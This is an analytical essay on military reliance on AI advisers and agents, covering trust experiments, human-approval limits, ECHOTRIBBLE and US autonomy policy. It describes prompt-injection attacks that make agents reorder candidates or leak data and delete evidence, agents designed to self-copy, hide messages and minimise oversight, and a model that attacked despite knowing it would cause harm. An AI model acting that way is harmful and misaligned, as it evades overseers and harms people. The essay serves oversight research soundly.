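Some wrong results will reach the officer who reads an agent's morning summary, however well the brigade contains and vets the agent. Hay and other military writers expect that officer to trust the agent too much, while their critics reply that people often reject machines that perform better than they do. Very little research tests either claim on military personnel. In the most direct test so far, West Point cadets followed an algorithm's bad advice less than half as often as comparable civilians did. This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that training caused the difference, and the experiment did not involve agents.

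### The West Point experiment

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy with 702 members of the public. The cadets took the survey in May 2025 for a tiny amount of course credit. All were taking a compulsory course in international relations, and 45% of those invited completed the survey. The public group came from an earlier survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries and included only people aged 25 or under who had attended university.

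Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy from the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with a limit of 7 or 10 seconds each. The first five were easier. In the last five, the image completely hid one of the three features, so nobody could be sure of the answer.

In most rounds, participants gave an answer, received advice, and could then keep or change their answer. The survey described the adviser as either an algorithm or a human analyst, which had either undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still being tested. The advice was randomly right or wrong. In about one round in nine, participants received no advice and their first answer was final.

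Cadets changed their answer in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was described as well tested and in 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. The public changed at almost the same rate for both (11.7% and 11.4%). Neither group treated algorithmic advisers very differently from human ones. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust, but the adviser described as well tested was no more accurate than the other, so the cadets were trusting the description. An officer who relies on a vendor's assurance of extensive testing could make the same mistake.

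### What the percentages count

The researchers measured mistakes in the easier rounds where an algorithm gave the advice, because participants could check that advice against the image.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds counted | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Followed wrong advice, as an adjusted share of rounds with wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Rejected correct advice, as the study defines it | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

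The 3.9% and 9.0% are shares of all these rounds, including those in which the advice was right, so nobody could have followed wrong advice. Four of the survey's nine conditions involved an algorithm, so 236 cadets doing five easier rounds each should produce about 524 rounds (236 × 5 × 4/9), close to the 516 in the table. The advice was wrong in about half of those 516 rounds. Twenty mistakes in 258 rounds is 7.8%, close to the 8.3% that Kahn and colleagues estimate after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, trust in AI and background in AI. The second pair of figures is therefore the better guide to how often people follow bad advice when they receive it.

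The figures for rejecting correct advice are harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets were no better than the public at accepting correct advice, and that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups. But their count of algorithm aversion seems to include everyone who received correct advice and did not change their answer, even if that answer was already right. The cadets' 229 cases are about 89% of the rounds with correct advice. Since cadets had identified 77% of the aircraft correctly during practice, most of the 229 were probably cadets agreeing with the algorithm.

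A fairer measure would include only the rounds in which correct advice contradicted the first answer. If cadets' first answers were wrong as often as during practice, they corrected themselves in 29 of about 59 such rounds, or about half. The same calculation for the public gives 78 of 382, or about a fifth. On these numbers, the cadets were better at accepting good advice as well as at refusing bad advice. But if both groups got 65% of their first answers right under time pressure, the shares would be nearly equal, at 32% for the cadets and 28% for the public. The published figures are not enough to tell which assumption is closer to the truth.

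The advice was also no better than a coin toss, because there were only two possible answers and it was right half the time. Participants therefore lost nothing on average by ignoring it. Reluctance to switch would do more harm with a good system. Suppose an algorithm is right 95% of the time, a cadet is right 77% of the time, and their errors are independent. A cadet who accepts half of the algorithm's correct objections and a tenth of its wrong ones would be right about 87% of the time, eight points below the algorithm alone.

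### Did training make the difference?

Kahn and colleagues think West Point's military and AI education probably helped, but say they cannot prove it because they did not compare trained cadets with untrained ones or test the same cadets before and after a course. West Point also selects its students, so the cadets may have been more careful than other young people before they arrived. Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) goes further than the researchers and treats the result as evidence that training works.

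The two groups also took the survey three years apart, the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become common. Kahn and colleagues reply that identifying an aircraft doesn't depend on knowledge of technology, and that most people still know little about AI. But they accept that greater exposure to AI tools since 2022 partly explains the cadets' higher scores for AI knowledge and experience.

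The groups may also have differed because the cadets were better at the task. The cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, barely better than guessing. People who can see that an aircraft is friendly have good reason to ignore an algorithm that calls it hostile. The difference between the groups remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, which is evidence against this explanation, but five rounds give only a rough measure of skill.

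The same adjustment casts doubt on the idea that AI education protected the cadets. Within each group, participants with more background in AI were no less likely to follow wrong advice. Something about the cadets seems to have helped, but it could have been general military training, motivation or West Point's selection process.

The experiment also put its participants under much less strain than a headquarters at war would. It took a median of 12 minutes, nobody was exhausted or in danger, and a wrong answer harmed no one. It could not measure errors of omission, because participants had no chance to correct themselves in the rounds without advice. Every participant also gave an answer before seeing the advice, whereas an officer using a real system often sees its recommendation first. Horowitz himself told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average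 military right now".

### A little knowledge, and what officers say they trust

The full survey of 9,000 adults suggests that some kinds of training could backfire. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, scored each person's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience with it. People with the lowest scores had a 20% chance of changing their answer after advice from an algorithm. The chance rose to 25% for people with somewhat higher scores, then fell to 16% for those with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn explain this with the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners learn enough to feel confident but not enough to know what they are missing.

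If the same is true of soldiers, an hour's introduction to AI might make them rely on it more, and only longer training would make them more discerning. But the survey compared different people at one moment rather than following the same people as they learned. It also counted changes of answer the same way whether the advice was right or wrong, so it cannot show whether people at the top of the scale were resisting bad advice or taking less advice of any kind.

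Higher-ranking officers say they are wary of machines that act alone. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports a survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Each officer read nine descriptions of an AI-enabled technology that the Army might use in a large war, and rated their trust in it. Features such as its purpose, its accuracy, its independence and the casualties it caused varied randomly across the descriptions.

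On a scale from 0 to 1, officers' average trust was 0.59 for fully autonomous systems and 0.68 for those that shared control with a person. Trust was also lower for systems that people operated entirely by hand than for those with shared control, so more human control did not always bring more trust. Trust rose from 0.59 for moderately precise systems to 0.70 for the most precise, and fell to 0.47 for those that caused the most civilian deaths. One officer wanted more than 95% accuracy from any strike system that had no human to hold accountable.

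Lushenko argues that these results contradict the claim that service members defer uncritically to machines. They do show that senior officers can explain what would make a system deserve trust. But nobody in the survey used a machine, and a description that states how many civilians a system will kill gives officers information they lack when making a real decision. An officer who reports distrusting fully autonomous weapons in a survey may still accept an agent's fuel estimate late at night without checking it.

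### Who notices that an agent has turned?

The West Point experiment and the survey by Horowitz and Kahn dealt with advice from machines. Lushenko asked about systems that may act by themselves, but measured only opinions. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) watched people use agents that carried out tasks, but the 303 participants were civilians recruited online.

The researchers built nine realistic tasks for AI agents, such as ranking job candidates, answering email and booking travel, and gave each participant three. Participants did not know that the researchers had compromised every agent. In one task, a hidden instruction in a CV changed the ranking of the candidates. In another, a hostile email made the agent send out private information and then delete the evidence. Afterwards the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual, and counted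 both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing.

Among people who saw only a general warning at the start, 8.6% noticed something odd. The rate was 20% when a small reminder appeared with every answer, and 25% when a suspicious result triggered an alert that interrupted the work until the user acknowledged it. Far fewer people could describe what had gone wrong, only 2.7% of those with the general warning. The paper gives two different sets of sizes for these groups, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. Every task contained an attack, so the results don't show how often people would have reported something odd about an agent that wasn't under attack.

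The alerts worked best where checking was easy. With the interrupting alert, the share of people who noticed the attack rose from 9.8% to 50% for an agent that searched the web, but only from 9.3% to 15% for the one that handled email. Some people who missed an attack said the alerts had made them feel safer, because they took a warning as a sign that the system was well protected. Adding warnings to a headquarters' agents could therefore make officers trust the agents more without making them better at checking them.

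Technical expertise did not help either. With the general warning, 6.8% of IT specialists noticed an attack, compared with 9.6% of other users. Li and colleagues call this an "expert's paradox", which may read too much into a small difference, but the result does not suggest that people who understand computers are better at catching a hijacked agent. Before the tasks, 76% of participants said they often checked AI output, yet in one analysis those who claimed to check most noticed attacks no more often than the rest. This is a good reason not to judge officers' reliance on machines from surveys such as Lushenko's.

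Civilians with nothing at stake may be less alert than a staff officer whose unit depends on the result. But they were also fresh and spent only about 25 minutes each on the tasks, and an officer who has read a sound summary from the same agent every morning for months may be less alert than they were. Until somebody repeats the experiment in a headquarters, it is the best available evidence that the cadets' good results with advice may not carry over to agents.

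### The Vincennes and the Patriots

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues describe this as a case of algorithm aversion. They say the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, substituted their own wrong judgement.

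The Stanley Center, a US policy organisation, gives almost the opposite account, in which Aegis misidentified the airliner as a fighter and the crew trusted it too much to object. The Navy's investigation fits the first account better. The ship's computers had recorded the airliner climbing away from the airport, while members of the crew reported that it was descending towards them. Either account is compatible with a badly designed display, which the Stanley Center blames in part. A crew that struggles to find the right number on a screen may not know what the machine shows, so its mistakes may not reflect either trust or distrust.

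In 2003 the Army's Patriot crews trusted their system too much. It misclassified two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq, and three people died. In some of that year's friendly-fire incidents, a person had to approve each launch, and an operator confirmed a target that the system had misidentified. CSET attributes this trust to the Army's guidance and training, and to crews' memory of Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War. The guidance made automatic engagement the default because ballistic missiles leave so little time to decide, and the training relied on rote drills.

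The drills prepared crews for large numbers of missiles, but most of what flew over Iraq in 2003 was friendly. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, there were nine ballistic missile attacks that Patriot might have had to stop in the first 30 days of fighting, and 41,000 aircraft sorties. If every sortie had passed within range of a battery and the system had mistaken one in 4,000 for a missile, it would have produced about ten false alarms and at most nine real ones. An operator who approved every launch would have been wrong more than half the time, even though the system correctly identified 99.975% of friendly aircraft.

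Training has to teach people when a particular system is likely to be wrong. A general order to be more sceptical of machines might have saved the aircraft in Iraq, but it would not have helped the crew of the Vincennes, who needed to believe their instruments. Trust can also swing from one extreme to the other within weeks, as it did when the US military took Patriot offline after the second shootdown. A useful lesson for a Patriot crew in 2003 would have been that an alarm is much less likely to be right when almost everything in the sky is friendly.

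### What military writers want to train

Hay, in his essay for the Modern War Institute, wants leaders to question an AI's output in front of their subordinates. This is a sensible response to the NASA crews who talked less when a computer gave them cues, since a junior officer who hears the commander challenge the machine may feel freer to do the same. Nobody has tested whether it reduces errors in a headquarters. In the study by Li and colleagues, people who said they had relied on their own judgement still noticed attacks only 19.6% of the time, compared with 14.1% for all participants. Questions can also become a formality if they are easy to answer with a yes, like "Are we sure about this?" Someone has to check the agent's work to answer a question like "Which reports did the agent leave out?"

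Hay also wants units to practise with their AI degraded, cut off or manipulated, much as they practise with a map and compass in case GPS fails. These exercises teach two different skills. When an enemy jams the network, the staff know they have lost the AI and must remember how to plan without it. If an enemy manipulates the AI instead, it seems to be working normally, so the staff first have to notice that something is wrong. A unit that is very good with a map and compass could still follow a GPS receiver that was giving it a false position.

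Li and colleagues, who call their test system a "security flight simulator", suggest that practice against simulated attacks would help people notice attacks. Among participants who had the reminders or the interrupting alerts and noticed an attack, over 90% said they would be more careful in future. But the researchers did not test them again, and people who have just caught an agent misbehaving are likely to say so. Most participants noticed nothing, so an exercise would also need an instructor to show trainees afterwards what they had missed.

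Too many simulated attacks in training could teach soldiers to reject a good system. This may happen if half the recommendations in an exercise are false but only one in a hundred is false in real operations. Patriot crews who drilled against missiles similarly learned to expect them. Instructors should include long stretches in which the machine is right. They should also count the good advice that staff refused as well as the bad advice they followed, because a unit scored only on the latter could get a perfect score by ignoring everything.

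Officers could also decide before they see the machine's advice. An officer who has already judged that a convoy should take the southern road will at least notice when the software recommends the northern one. The West Point experiment can't show whether this helps, because every participant decided first. Researchers would have to show some participants the advice at the start and compare the results. The method also takes time, and it suits advisory software better than agents, because an officer who worked out every fuel estimate before reading the agent's version would save no work. Doing this for one estimate in ten, though, would keep the officer in practice and give the unit a regular check on the agent.

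Hay's proposal for experiments at the Army's combat training centres is the most valuable of these ideas, because it could show whether the others work. He would also use the experiments to find limits, such as how much sleep a staff can lose before it starts accepting bad recommendations, just as engineers set a safe operating temperature for a tank. The Army could train some headquarters, chosen at random, and not others, then give both groups the same mix of good and bad recommendations. It could also set the software not to report an approaching drone, which would test for the errors of omission that the West Point survey could not measure.

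Such an experiment would have to be fairly large. Suppose untrained staffs follow bad advice 18% of the time and training cuts this to 8%, roughly the difference between the public and the cadets. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 180 decisions on bad advice in each group. If each headquarters faced ten bad recommendations, they would need 18 headquarters per group, and more in practice because decisions by the same staff are not independent. They would also need to retest the officers months later, since officers who are alert the week after a course may not stay alert.

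### What training cannot fix

Some failures show no signs that operators could notice. In the last days of the 1991 Gulf War, a Patriot battery failed to intercept a Scud missile that killed 28 soldiers in a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) explains that the software lost precision when it ran for a long time without a restart. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a correction, but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to leave the system running for so long. Teaching the crews to question Patriot's output would not have revealed the fault, but talking with the programmers might have.

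Ding argues that the Pentagon usually fixes a system's requirements first and lets operators try it near the end, when changes are expensive. He cites John Hawley, an Army psychologist who tested an early Patriot interface and found it so easy to set wrongly that an insect landing on it could have changed its settings. The Army fielded the interface anyway because it had already spent the money. Ding also cites a study of military aviation accidents that found that 70% to 90% of decisions affecting safety are made at the concept stage, long before anyone trains a crew.

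*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, goes further and calls brittleness, opacity and vulnerability to attack "upstream design problems, not operator problems". It recommends that the Pentagon certify systems before it awards a contract. Design does determine how much a trained officer can do, but the paper overstates its case if it means that operators hardly matter. The Army and the Navy have air defence systems with very similar automatic functions, and CSET blames much of the Patriot crews' misplaced trust on how the Army chose to use the system.

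For the brigade's summary agent, the change could be small. Suppose the agent reads 40 reports each morning and uses 25. An officer who has learned to ask what is missing would have to compare the summary with all 40 reports, and would probably skip that check on a busy morning. If ordinary software listed links to the 15 unused reports beside the summary, the officer could look through them in a few minutes and find the contractor's warning about the northern road.

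## Can human approval keep pace with agents in military operations?

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advised organisations in May 2026 to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Armed forces plan to use them for riskier and more sensitive work. The Pentagon is building Agent Network for battle management, and Army Cyber Command wants agents to help "operate and secure the network, defend the network, or attack the network", as MeriTalk reports.

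Army Cyber Command's main safeguard is human approval. Its commander, Lt. Gen. Eubank, said in August that people were responsible for all risk and that the command had let no agent take risks on its own, according to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’*. By October he was asking, "How do we incrementally reduce the guardrails over time?", according to The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents*.

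The agencies recommend that a person approve high-stakes actions, which an agent restricted to low-risk tasks would never take. They would also let organisations give agents more independence in stages, but they warn that agents can outpace the people monitoring them. People can properly review a limited number of important actions, but not everything thousands of agents do. Once an agent is hiding inside an enemy's network, people may be unable to approve anything it does.

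### ECHOTRIBBLE

The hardest case is an Army Cyber Command programme codenamed ECHOTRIBBLE. Sam Biddle of The Intercept revealed details of it in October 2026, using documents that the Army had circulated to possible contractors. According to Help Net Security's summary of the documents, the Army wants agents that can move through an adversary's network by themselves, find a target, and either disable it temporarily or permanently, or delete it. In a scenario shown to vendors, an agent loaded onto a laptop finds other possible targets on the same network and builds copies of itself for an iPad, an Apple desktop and a Windows 11 PC.

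The agents are meant to report to the Army as little as possible, hide any messages they have to send, and erase themselves afterwards, ideally before the victim notices. The Cyber Fusion Innovation Center, a defence nonprofit that is developing the tool with the Army, states on its project page that the tool "must operate with minimal human oversight". Oversight has to be minimal because a defender might detect any message the agents send, and because they also have to work on air-gapped networks, which have no outside connection.

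The Army received 65 proposals and narrowed them to five in early October, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Army reportedly developing program that would deploy AI agents*. It chose one candidate on 8 October for a future contract, according to KultureGeek's *ECHOTRIBBLE*, which found no sign of a tool in service. Operators could set triggers that determine what the agents attack and where. Nobody outside the programme knows how an agent would recognise the limits of its target, or what would make it stop. "Minimal" oversight could mean that an officer approves each target and the agent does the rest, or it could mean even less human control. Army Cyber Command did not answer Biddle's questions about how it would prevent unintended damage.

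Hyrum Anderson, who runs an AI security company, worries that an agent could do damage on its way to the right target. An adversary may have staged its operation inside an American water utility, for example, and the agent could take the utility down. William Marcellino of the research organisation RAND says commanders trust 19-year-old Marines with live rounds because the Marines know enough about the world to sense when they shouldn't shoot. He thinks current public AI lacks that knowledge. The tests of Mythos 5 suggest a different problem, since the model usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person, and then attacked anyway.

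### Approving actions, approving limits and standing by to stop

People can control an agent by approving each action, approving a plan with limits, or watching it and stepping in to stop it if needed. Military writers call the first a human in the loop and the last a human on the loop. Suppose an agent defends an Army network and can block outside addresses, lock accounts and disconnect machines.

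An officer who must approve each action can stop an agent from disconnecting a server that she knows handles medical evacuations. Approval catches a mistake before it does harm, but only if the mistake is visible in the request. It does not catch harm that results from a series of individually harmless steps by the agent, or an intrusion that the agent never mentions. Malicious software can also spread while a request waits for approval.

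The officer could instead approve a plan that lets the agent lock accounts and disconnect up to five workstations over the next six hours, but not touch a server. Separate software enforces these limits. She can take an hour to decide and consult the people who depend on the network, which she could never do for a single request. But she has no say over the agent's choices within the limits, so it might lock the commander's account during an attack. The limits can also become outdated, for example if a medical team moves its work from the server to one of the workstations. Project Griffin, the Army's planned system for responding to intruders, seems to take this approach, because officials describe it as acting within parameters that an operator sets.

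An officer who only watches can notice a pattern she couldn't see in any single request, such as 40 locked accounts in a minute, but she will usually be too late to prevent the first mistake. If the agent acts every two seconds and she needs a minute to notice a problem, understand it and stop the agent, it will take another 30 actions first. Stopping it then helps only if somebody can undo those actions, which is easy for a locked account but not for a stolen file.

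ECHOTRIBBLE would rule out most of this oversight. Officers could not approve each action without frequent messages from the agent, which the Army wants to avoid. An order to stop would have to reach every copy, including any on an air-gapped network. Officers could still approve the plan before launch, but this would be a weaker control than in the Army's own network, where the Army controls the software that enforces an agent's limits. In an enemy's network, the limits have to be built into the agent. Without needing any contact with the agent, the Army could rely on a built-in timer that erases every copy after a set number of hours, and on ordinary code that checks each new machine against a list of permitted targets. The list would help only if the Army knew the network well enough to write it, and an agent that has to explore on its own is most useful in networks the Army does not know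 well.

### How many reviewers would it take?

In mid-April, users of GenAI.mil ran about 180,000 agent sessions a week, or roughly 25,000 a day. Suppose that agents in military operations were equally busy, that each session included ten consequential actions, and that a person spent 30 seconds reviewing each one. The GenAI.mil agents mostly do paperwork, however, and few of them would take ten consequential actions in a session.

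These figures give 250,000 reviews a day. At 30 seconds each, they would take about 2,083 hours, or 260 eight-hour shifts. A department of three million people could find 260 reviewers, but each would have to decide 960 requests per shift without a break, and 30 seconds is too short to open an agent's log and check what the agent read. At five minutes each, the reviews would fill about 2,600 shifts a day, and that number would double whenever the agents' workload did.

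Sorting the actions by consequence changes the result. In the table, which uses invented shares, most of the review time goes to the few actions that could do the most harm.

| Consequence | Actions a day | Review | Eight-hour shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (90%) | 225,000 | One in 100, for 30 seconds | 2 |
| Medium (9%) | 22,500 | All, for 30 seconds | 23 |
| High (1%) | 2,500 | All, for ten minutes | 52 |
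| Total | 250,000 | | About 78 |

The work falls by 70%, and reviewers spend 20 times as long on each of the most serious actions. The Pentagon already uses a version of this approach for software. Under rules that took effect on 8 September 2026, a person must approve AI-generated changes to functions critical to security or safety, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Other AI-generated code must pass the same kind of review and testing as human-written code.

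This approach then depends on sorting actions correctly. If one in 1,000 of the actions rated "low" were serious, there would be 225 serious actions among them each day, and the random check would find about two. The agent should not do the sorting, because a hijacked agent could label its own theft as routine. Ordinary software can sort actions by the tool and data involved, so that any email to an outside address is rated "high". But that software would not flag a misleading summary, because saving a summary is a routine action.

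Averages also understate the workload at the busiest times. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each request can handle 120 an hour. If 600 arrive during the first hour of a cyber attack, the last will wait about four hours, by which time the attack may be over. Pugh, the Army's cyber adviser, says Griffin began with the question of how to respond to thousands of autonomous attacks. For that purpose, approving actions in advance, within tight limits, makes more sense than reviewing requests one by one.

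The limits should depend on how easily someone can reverse a mistake. Pugh says the Army's existing monitoring platform detects malicious activity with a success rate of roughly 90%, according to The Vanguard USA. He may mean that it finds 90% of attacks, in which case the false alarm rate is unknown. If he means that one alarm in ten is false, an agent that acted on 1,000 alarms would be wrong about 100 times. The Army could accept that if the agent blocked an address for ten minutes each time, but not if it disconnected a field hospital.

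### What happened in two wargames

Approving a whole plan gives people more time, but they may not use it well. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes two exercises at the US Army War College in July 2025 in which students used Donovan, a Scale AI product that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o. Donovan advised the students and took no action itself.

In a Pacific wargame on 18 July, the organisers discouraged one team from using Donovan at the start because of problems in earlier experiments. As soon as the rules allowed, the team asked it for a plan. The plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources. The players noticed the flaw half an hour into the game, but one of them still defended the plan, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf think the first answer anchored the team's thinking, delayed necessary changes and nearly made it lose the game.

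This is a more realistic picture of approval than an officer clicking a button. The team accepted the plan freely and knew enough to find the flaw, but found it only after starting to carry the plan out. An agent with permission to issue orders could have sent dozens in that half hour. The team might have found the flaw sooner if someone had asked which resources the plan required before the team accepted it.

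The other exercise, on 1 July, asked Army strategists to propose a US response to a Chinese cyber attack. Their final policy was far less aggressive than Donovan's first recommendation, so they did not simply defer to it. But neither they nor Donovan brought up Taiwan. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative AI cannot reason about unprecedented situations because it depends on patterns in existing data. One exercise with a model from 2024 is far too little evidence for that claim, especially since the strategists missed Taiwan too. It is better evidence that a person and a machine can overlook the same issue, in which case requiring the person's approval does not correct the omission.

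Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence "anecdotal and experiential". They report no comparison with a team that had no AI, so nobody can tell whether Donovan made either group worse. Their most useful advice is that staff should stop using the AI when they no longer understand the plan, because a person will have to brief it and live with the consequences. A headquarters could apply this by letting an officer approve an agent's plan only after explaining it to the commander without the agent's help.

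### Whether a person has to approve at all

In *The Agentic Database and Military Command*, Annett and Giordano (2025) reject agents as the main drivers of command. Both work at the National Defense University, a Pentagon institution, but write in a personal capacity. They are responding to a commercial argument for databases that reason and act on their own. They think businesses' demand for speed could override the military's need to verify decisions. An agent that does something nobody programmed or expected may also exceed the commander's intent, which they call "insubordination by algorithm". They value a commander's ability to slow things down, which opposing agents might not do when reacting to each other.

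Annett and Giordano's strongest point is about pace, because the delay that approval causes can be valuable. An officer who waits an hour before answering a suspected attack may learn that it was a technical fault. But mission command relies on subordinates who depart from a plan that no longer works, so unexpected conduct is not always insubordination. Annett and Giordano add that current AI cannot imagine alternative courses of action or understand other people's suffering. They offer no tests of this claim, but their case for keeping people in charge does not depend on it, since a court or a parliament could not hold a machine to account even if it reasoned perfectly about ethics.

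*Agentic AI and the “Human-in-the-Loop” Luxury in Modern Defense*, a column by Joey Gagnard in the security publication The Cipher Brief, is more cautious than its headline, which presents a human in the loop as a luxury. Gagnard is enthusiastic about agents that carry out a series of actions without human prompting, but he fears that when AI reacts to AI, the time for diplomacy will shrink from hours to milliseconds. He wants a treaty to verify that countries keep a human on the loop. A human on the loop can only watch and intervene, which would be little help against an escalation that takes milliseconds, so the treaty would also have to make the machines wait.

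Human approval is also a separate matter from lawful conduct. The law of armed conflict requires a force to aim its attacks at military targets, take precautions to spare civilians, and call off an attack that would harm them excessively, but it has no express rule that a person must approve each action. A ship's defences may lawfully fire at incoming missiles over empty sea without anyone approving each shot. An officer who personally approves the bombing of a hospital full of patients may be committing a war crime. The ship's captain has to judge beforehand whether the sea is likely to stay empty. ECHOTRIBBLE's operators would have to make the same kind of judgement about a network they may only partly know, which is a better reason for caution than the missing approvals.

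### Who answers for an agent's act

Under the international doctrine of command responsibility, a commander can be guilty of a subordinate's war crime if he knew or had reason to know of it and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish it. The doctrine fits agents badly because it depends on a subordinate having committed a crime. No court can put an agent on trial, and an agent may be incapable of the intent that most war crimes require. Without a crime by the subordinate, a prosecutor may be unable to convict the commander under this doctrine.

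Prosecutors would have a clearer case against commanders for their own conduct, such as knowingly releasing an agent that would attack civilians. Military law can also punish carelessness in performing a duty. But Gagnard considers it legally unclear whether the developer, the operator or the commander is responsible for an agent's error. The commander's responsibility is clearer outside the courts. Armed forces routinely remove commanders for their units' failures without proving a crime, and Wilcox and Metcalf insist that the commander remains responsible for what happens, whatever the staff used to plan it.

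Since the summer of 2026, commanders have had reason to know that agents can attack the wrong organisations, because several developers have disclosed that this happened in tests. If an ECHOTRIBBLE agent shut down a water utility, its commander could hardly claim that nobody had foreseen it. Investigators would ask what the commander had done about that risk before launch.

The form of approval also affects who gets the blame. A sergeant who approves 960 requests in a shift will have his name on every entry in the log, even though the officers who decided that 30 seconds and one sergeant were enough had more influence on the result. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to define in policy who is legally accountable for an agent and who owns the risk. Before an agent starts work, the brigade would therefore need to name the officer who sets its limits and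 staffs its reviews.

Good records help an inquiry but do not settle it. Project Griffin has to keep a "complete and automated audit trail" of its actions, according to DefenseScoop. The trail might show that an agent disconnected a server because of a certain pattern of traffic, but Annett and Giordano point out that knowing which data led to an action does not explain whether the action was justified. The person who allowed the agent to disconnect servers has to explain that, preferably in writing and beforehand. An agent that erases itself, as in ECHOTRIBBLE, may also erase the evidence of what it did, so investigators could be left with only the launch order and a few brief reports.

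### What US policy on autonomous weapons covers

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The original definition, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, covers a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. An agent that proposes targets to an officer or plans fuel deliveries falls outside that definition.

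The directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase that has never had a clear definition, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). The directive only determines which systems need an extra formal review before development, according to Lawfare, though many people believe it bans certain weapons. In 2023, Michael Horowitz, a co-author of the West Point study who then ran the Pentagon office responsible for the directive, said that it does not cover early research or field experiments, Breaking Defense reported.

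It does not cover cyber weapons either. Horowitz said other policies govern them, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). Under the 2023 version, a drone that chose and attacked a vehicle by itself would normally need the extra review. An ECHOTRIBBLE agent that chose and disabled a power station's computers would not, even if it did more harm than the drone.

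President Trump ordered a new version of the directive on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update it and requires a review every year after that. The update must ensure that AI systems respect the chain of command. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) adds that AI in service should be steerable and controllable, with clear lines of accountability. None of this requires a person to approve each action, but an agent built to avoid contact with its operators would be hard to call steerable.

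The Senate Armed Services Committee went further in its draft of the annual defence bill, which it finished on 10 June. Liang reports that the bill would require systems to let operators supervise them and intervene or shut them down, and to record how they selected targets. It would also require the Pentagon to collect reports of failures and near misses, and bar it from using AI for a decision to launch a nuclear weapon. If Congress applied the rules on supervision and shutdown to cyber agents, the Army would have to redesign ECHOTRIBBLE or seek an exception. The bill also relies on the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that systems work against an enemy who adapts, although the Pentagon had asked to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

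The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon. As of mid-November, Congress had not yet agreed on a final text. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the bill's future as uncertain after Democrats won both chambers in the midterms.
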